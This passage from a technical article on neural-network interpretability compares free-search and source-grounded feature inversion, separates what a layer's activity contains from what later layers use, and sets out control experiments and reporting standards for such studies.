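Accurate inversion is evidence that the activity contains something, and the spread of the matching inputs under noise is evidence about sensitivity. Neither involves the later layers, so neither can show use. (Pohl and colleagues use "sensitive" more broadly, for any feature that one can infer from a response.)

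### Information that the output ignores

A layer with three inputs shows how far the three properties can come apart:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(0.01x₃))

The network's output is h₁ + 100h₃, where h₁ and h₃ are the activities of the first and third units. For positive inputs:

| Input raised by 1 | Change in the activity | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
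| x₃ | 0.01 | 1 |

Inverting the noise-free activity recovers all three inputs exactly, including x₂, which has no effect on the output. If each unit has noise with standard deviation 0.1, estimates of x₂ are typically off by 0.1 and estimates of x₃ by 10. A cloud of matching inputs would therefore make x₂ look much more important than x₃, even though x₃ does affect the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar mismatches in an image transformer trained to count black shapes. The transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token, and computes its answer from an extra "class" token. Huang and Chang trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the count from single tokens. They also used *activation patching*, which copies part of the activity from one run into another, to see whether the answer changed.

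In the final layers, the probes could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. The probes did much worse in the middle layers, but copying one shape's token there from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one shape changed the answer from 1 to 2.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* reports an even clearer case in another image transformer. The classifier uses only the class token after the last layer, so setting any of the 49 patch tokens to zero at that point does not change its output. Inversion can still produce images from those patch tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

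Onoo and colleagues count leftover information as part of the representation because a readout can recover it. They conclude that abstraction need not discard the details of the input. Inversion supports that conclusion well, but it doesn't show that the network needs those details. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, that removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information.

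### Tracing a feature back through its own input

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* raises an objection that applies before the question of use arises. An ordinary, or "free", search finds inputs that are compatible with a feature, but these inputs may not show what information the feature retains from the photograph that produced it.

The proposed alternative, *source-grounded feature inversion*, does not search. It starts with the selected feature, for example one channel of a layer, and works backwards one block at a time:

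1. Run the network on the source input and keep its activities and local derivatives.
2. Carry the feature's activity h back through one block by the chain rule, which gives Jᵀh/C, where J is that block's Jacobian and C is the number of channels.
3. Multiply by a fitted matrix G to get a first estimate, y₀, of the activity before the block.
4. Send y₀ forward through the local derivatives and compare the result with h. Carry the difference back and use a second fitted matrix, D, to correct the estimate: y = y₀ + DJᵀ(h − Jy₀).
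5. Treat y as the new h and repeat until reaching the input.

The corrections are needed because the chain rule carries sensitivities, not activities. If a block triples its input, an activity of 2 becomes 6, and carrying the 6 back multiplies it by 3 again, giving 18. Dividing by 9 restores the 2. But if the block triples one photograph's activity and doubles another's, no single divisor works for both, and the second correction reduces the remaining error. Ordinary regression, usually on 4,096 images, determines both correction matrices, which then work for new images without refitting.

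In a test on 16 photographs with ResNet18, an image classifier, free search from three random starts matched the target features with a cosine similarity of 0.958. The resulting images barely resembled the photographs (a pixel similarity of 0.035) or each other (0.101). The source-grounded images had a pixel similarity of 0.939 to the photographs. They took 0.14 seconds each, not counting the time to fit the matrices, compared with 24 seconds for the search.

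The 0.939 is much less impressive than it looks, because the method already has access to the photograph through the derivatives. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a later paper by the same author, gives a counterexample. Suppose a layer has one unit that computes the length of its input:

h(x) = |x|

The input (3, 4) gives an activity of 5, as does every other point on the circle of radius 5 around the origin, such as (5, 0) and (0, −5), so the activity gives no information about the input's direction. The derivatives at (3, 4) are (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying them by 5 gives exactly (3, 4), but the direction comes entirely from the derivatives. Free searches from different starts would end at different points on the circle, which correctly shows that the activity does not determine the direction.

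A swap experiment on ResNet18 in the 2026 inversion paper combined the target feature from photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B. The resulting image had a similarity of 0.939 to B and only 0.034 to A, so the target had almost no influence on which photograph appeared. The target had more influence in the image transformer ViT-B/32, where a similar swap gave a similarity of 0.25 to the photograph that supplied the target and 0.10 to the one that supplied the derivatives.

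The paper argues that the target still matters, because a target of zero gives a blank image and different channels give different images. That is true, but it means the method shows how a feature connects to its source input and does not test what the activity contains. It can still be informative about those connections. When the selected feature was a single patch token of ViT-B/32, the same patch of the resulting image held 42% of the image's strength for a token at layer 2, but only 14% at layer 8 and 6.5% at layer 14.

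The same approach gave mixed results on GPT-2 Small. The test used 72 short texts ending in an ambiguous word such as "bank". When a layer-6 activity at that word was traced back to the input, 35% of the squared strength fell on words that settled its meaning, compared with 16% on randomly chosen words in similar positions. But layer 6 was chosen because this difference was largest there, and uncorrected backpropagation gave about the same difference.

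Another experiment removed groups of channels from three image classifiers. In all 48 combinations of model, depth and group size, removing the channels that most supported a decision weakened it more than removing random channels. This is good evidence that the networks use those channels. It doesn't validate the inverted images, because the experiment selected the channels by their gradients and never used the images to predict anything.

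### What only a free search can do

Source-grounded inversion needs a run of the network that produced the target. A noisy activity r may not match any noise-free run, and using the derivatives at the original input x instead gives a result that mostly shows x. For ResNet18, adding Gaussian noise of up to 10% to the target left the inverted image practically identical, so the method could not measure the noise's effect. ViT-B/32 responded more. Setting half of the target's channels to zero lowered the image's similarity to the photograph from 0.71 to 0.30.

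A source-grounded image may not reproduce the target activity, even when the image changes. When 512 such images, each made from a different photograph, were fed back into the network, the resulting activities had a cosine similarity to the target of 0.65 for ResNet18 and 0.25 for ViT-B/32. Free search runs every candidate through the network, so it always provides a residual that measures how well the candidate matches the target. It can also handle targets with no source input, such as activities predicted from brain scans, and it can find model metamers. Because these look nothing like the source, they reveal what a layer ignores.

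Free search is the right method for studying dropout, and it is worth measuring how much its results depend on the starting point and the prior.

### From an inverted image to a prediction

Shu uses inversion only to suggest hypotheses, then tests them by intervening in the network. In a classifier of pet photographs, inversion showed the background both in channels that raised a class score and in channels that lowered it. This suggested that the network retains information about the background but that its effects on the score cancel out.

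For example, if a layer has two units, each with activity b, an output that computes h₁ − h₂ does not depend on b, while one that computes h₁ + h₂ depends on it strongly. Shu calls the presence of the same information in separate groups of units *shared encoding*, and the adding and subtracting *signed readout*. Weakening the second unit should therefore make the h₁ − h₂ output *more* dependent on b.

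When Shu changed the backgrounds of 444 pet photographs, the two groups of channels opposed each other in 266 of them, so the actual cancellation was modest.

To test the prediction, Shu blended faint textures into the backgrounds of bird photographs and looked for units in an image transformer that opposed the effect of this edit on the output. Shu selected the units using 512 photographs, then weakened the same units' response to the edit by 10% on 264 new photographs. The table gives the average change in the size of the edit's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (the raw score for a class). In each column, the output is the difference between two class scores.

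| Units weakened | Coot minus brambling | Black swan minus ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Weakening either group increased the edit's effect on one comparison and reduced it on the other, so whether units support or oppose an effect depends on which output one measures. The effects are tiny, partly because both the edit and the weakening were small. They are also averages, and only 97 of the 264 photographs showed both changes for group A and 115 for group B.

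In an earlier version of the test, Shu grouped neighboring units in the layer, and weakening them had no clear effect. Shu then chose scattered units by their measured effects. Weakening these had a much larger effect, which held up on the 264 new photographs. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong units, even if the hypothesis is right.

Inversion did poorly when Shu used it directly to predict how small pixel changes would rank by their effect on the network's decision. Across the 444 pet photographs, the correlation for inversion was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for the network's gradients, weighted by how pixels usually vary, was 0.994.

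### A protocol of controls

Suppose a researcher inverts noisy activities from a layer of a cat-and-dog classifier and finds that the matching inputs vary in background but keep the shape of the ears. The researcher might interpret this as evidence that training made the layer encode ear shape precisely and that later layers use ear shape to tell cats from dogs. Each of five checks could provide evidence against this interpretation.

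The first check is to invert the noise-free activity, starting from an image other than the original. If the residual is low but the reconstructed ears have the wrong shape, the layer does not determine their shape, at least not precisely enough for this search. If the residual is high or the search shows the signs of being stuck described earlier, the method has failed and the result is not evidence about how the layer represents ears.

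One check is to repeat the inversion on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, using noise of the same size relative to the activity. If the ears are just as stable there, training cannot be the reason they are stable.

Comparing a trained network with a random one is a demanding test, because random networks preserve images very well. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) inverted trained and random versions of the classifier VGG-19. For one deep layer, 100 steps on the random network gave a better image than 2,000 on the trained one. They had selected the random weights for how well they reconstructed a reference photograph, but unselected random weights also gave lower errors than the trained network. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports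 that random networks also gave better reconstructions when a trained decoder replaced the search. Errors grew quickly with depth in the trained network but only slowly in the random one.

What training *removes* is often more informative than what the layer keeps. If the random network preserves the ears and background equally well but the trained one preserves only the ears, training has selectively removed the background. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that a random network may simply pass on structure already present in its input.

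Judging how unusual the trained network is requires comparing it with more than one random network. If the ears are more stable in the trained network than in each of 19 random ones, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block has random weights. These comparisons can show when the precision appeared and which block is responsible for it.

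Starting some searches from photographs of animals with different ears tests whether the layer determines ear shape. If those ears survive with an equally low residual, it does not, and the original ears were stable only because the search began with them. Removing or replacing the prior, as in the earlier comparisons, tests whether the prior supplied the ears. If the ears become unstable without it while the residual stays just as low, the claim that the layer represents them is doubtful.

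A researcher can check an inversion by varying the noise level. When the noise is weak, halving its standard deviation should halve the spread of the matching inputs. If the spread hardly changes, it probably comes from the search. The ears should also stay more stable than the background over a range of noise levels. If the order reverses, the claim that the ears are more stable holds only for the noise level the researcher first tested.

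**Intervening on new inputs.** This is the only check that tests whether later layers use what the layer contains. The earlier ones test what it contains and how sensitive it is. The researcher can edit the ears in one set of photographs and find the direction in which the layer's activity changes. They then edit the ears in new photographs and undo the change in activity along that same direction. If later layers use it, the output should move back towards its value for the unedited photograph. The result counts against the interpretation if undoing equally large changes in random directions moves the output back just as far.

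*Position* (2026) argues that an explanation can seem convincing if researchers check it only on the data that produced it, so it is important to check it on new photographs. A good explanation should also predict which interventions will change the network's behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases where removing one part of a network had no effect because another part compensated, and others where an artificial activity had an effect through a pathway the network does not normally use. A negative result is therefore stronger if the researcher has also intervened on several candidate groups together, and a positive result if the altered activities resemble those the network produces for real photographs.

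### What a study should report

Readers need enough detail to tell which claim the evidence supports, so a study should state whether it is about what the activity contains, what the layer is sensitive to or what later layers use. It should give the layer, the type and size of the noise, the error measure, the prior, the starting points and the stopping rule. It should also report residuals next to the error of the original input, how many searches failed and what the researchers did with the failed searches.

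Researchers should also report how many features they examined, because testing 100 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce about five false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the fish's brain because it did not correct for the number of tests.

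Uncertainty should reflect the number of independent images. Ten thousand noisy runs on one photograph measure the spread of results around that photograph precisely, but they are evidence about only one photograph. For this reason, Shu averages the edits to each photograph before calculating uncertainty.

A useful conclusion about the ears might be that, under Gaussian dropout with a standard deviation of 0.5, their shape varied a third as much as in any of 19 untrained networks, and that undoing the ear-related change reversed 40% of its effect on the output in 200 new photographs. These numbers are invented, but another researcher could check a claim this specific more easily than "the layer represents ears".
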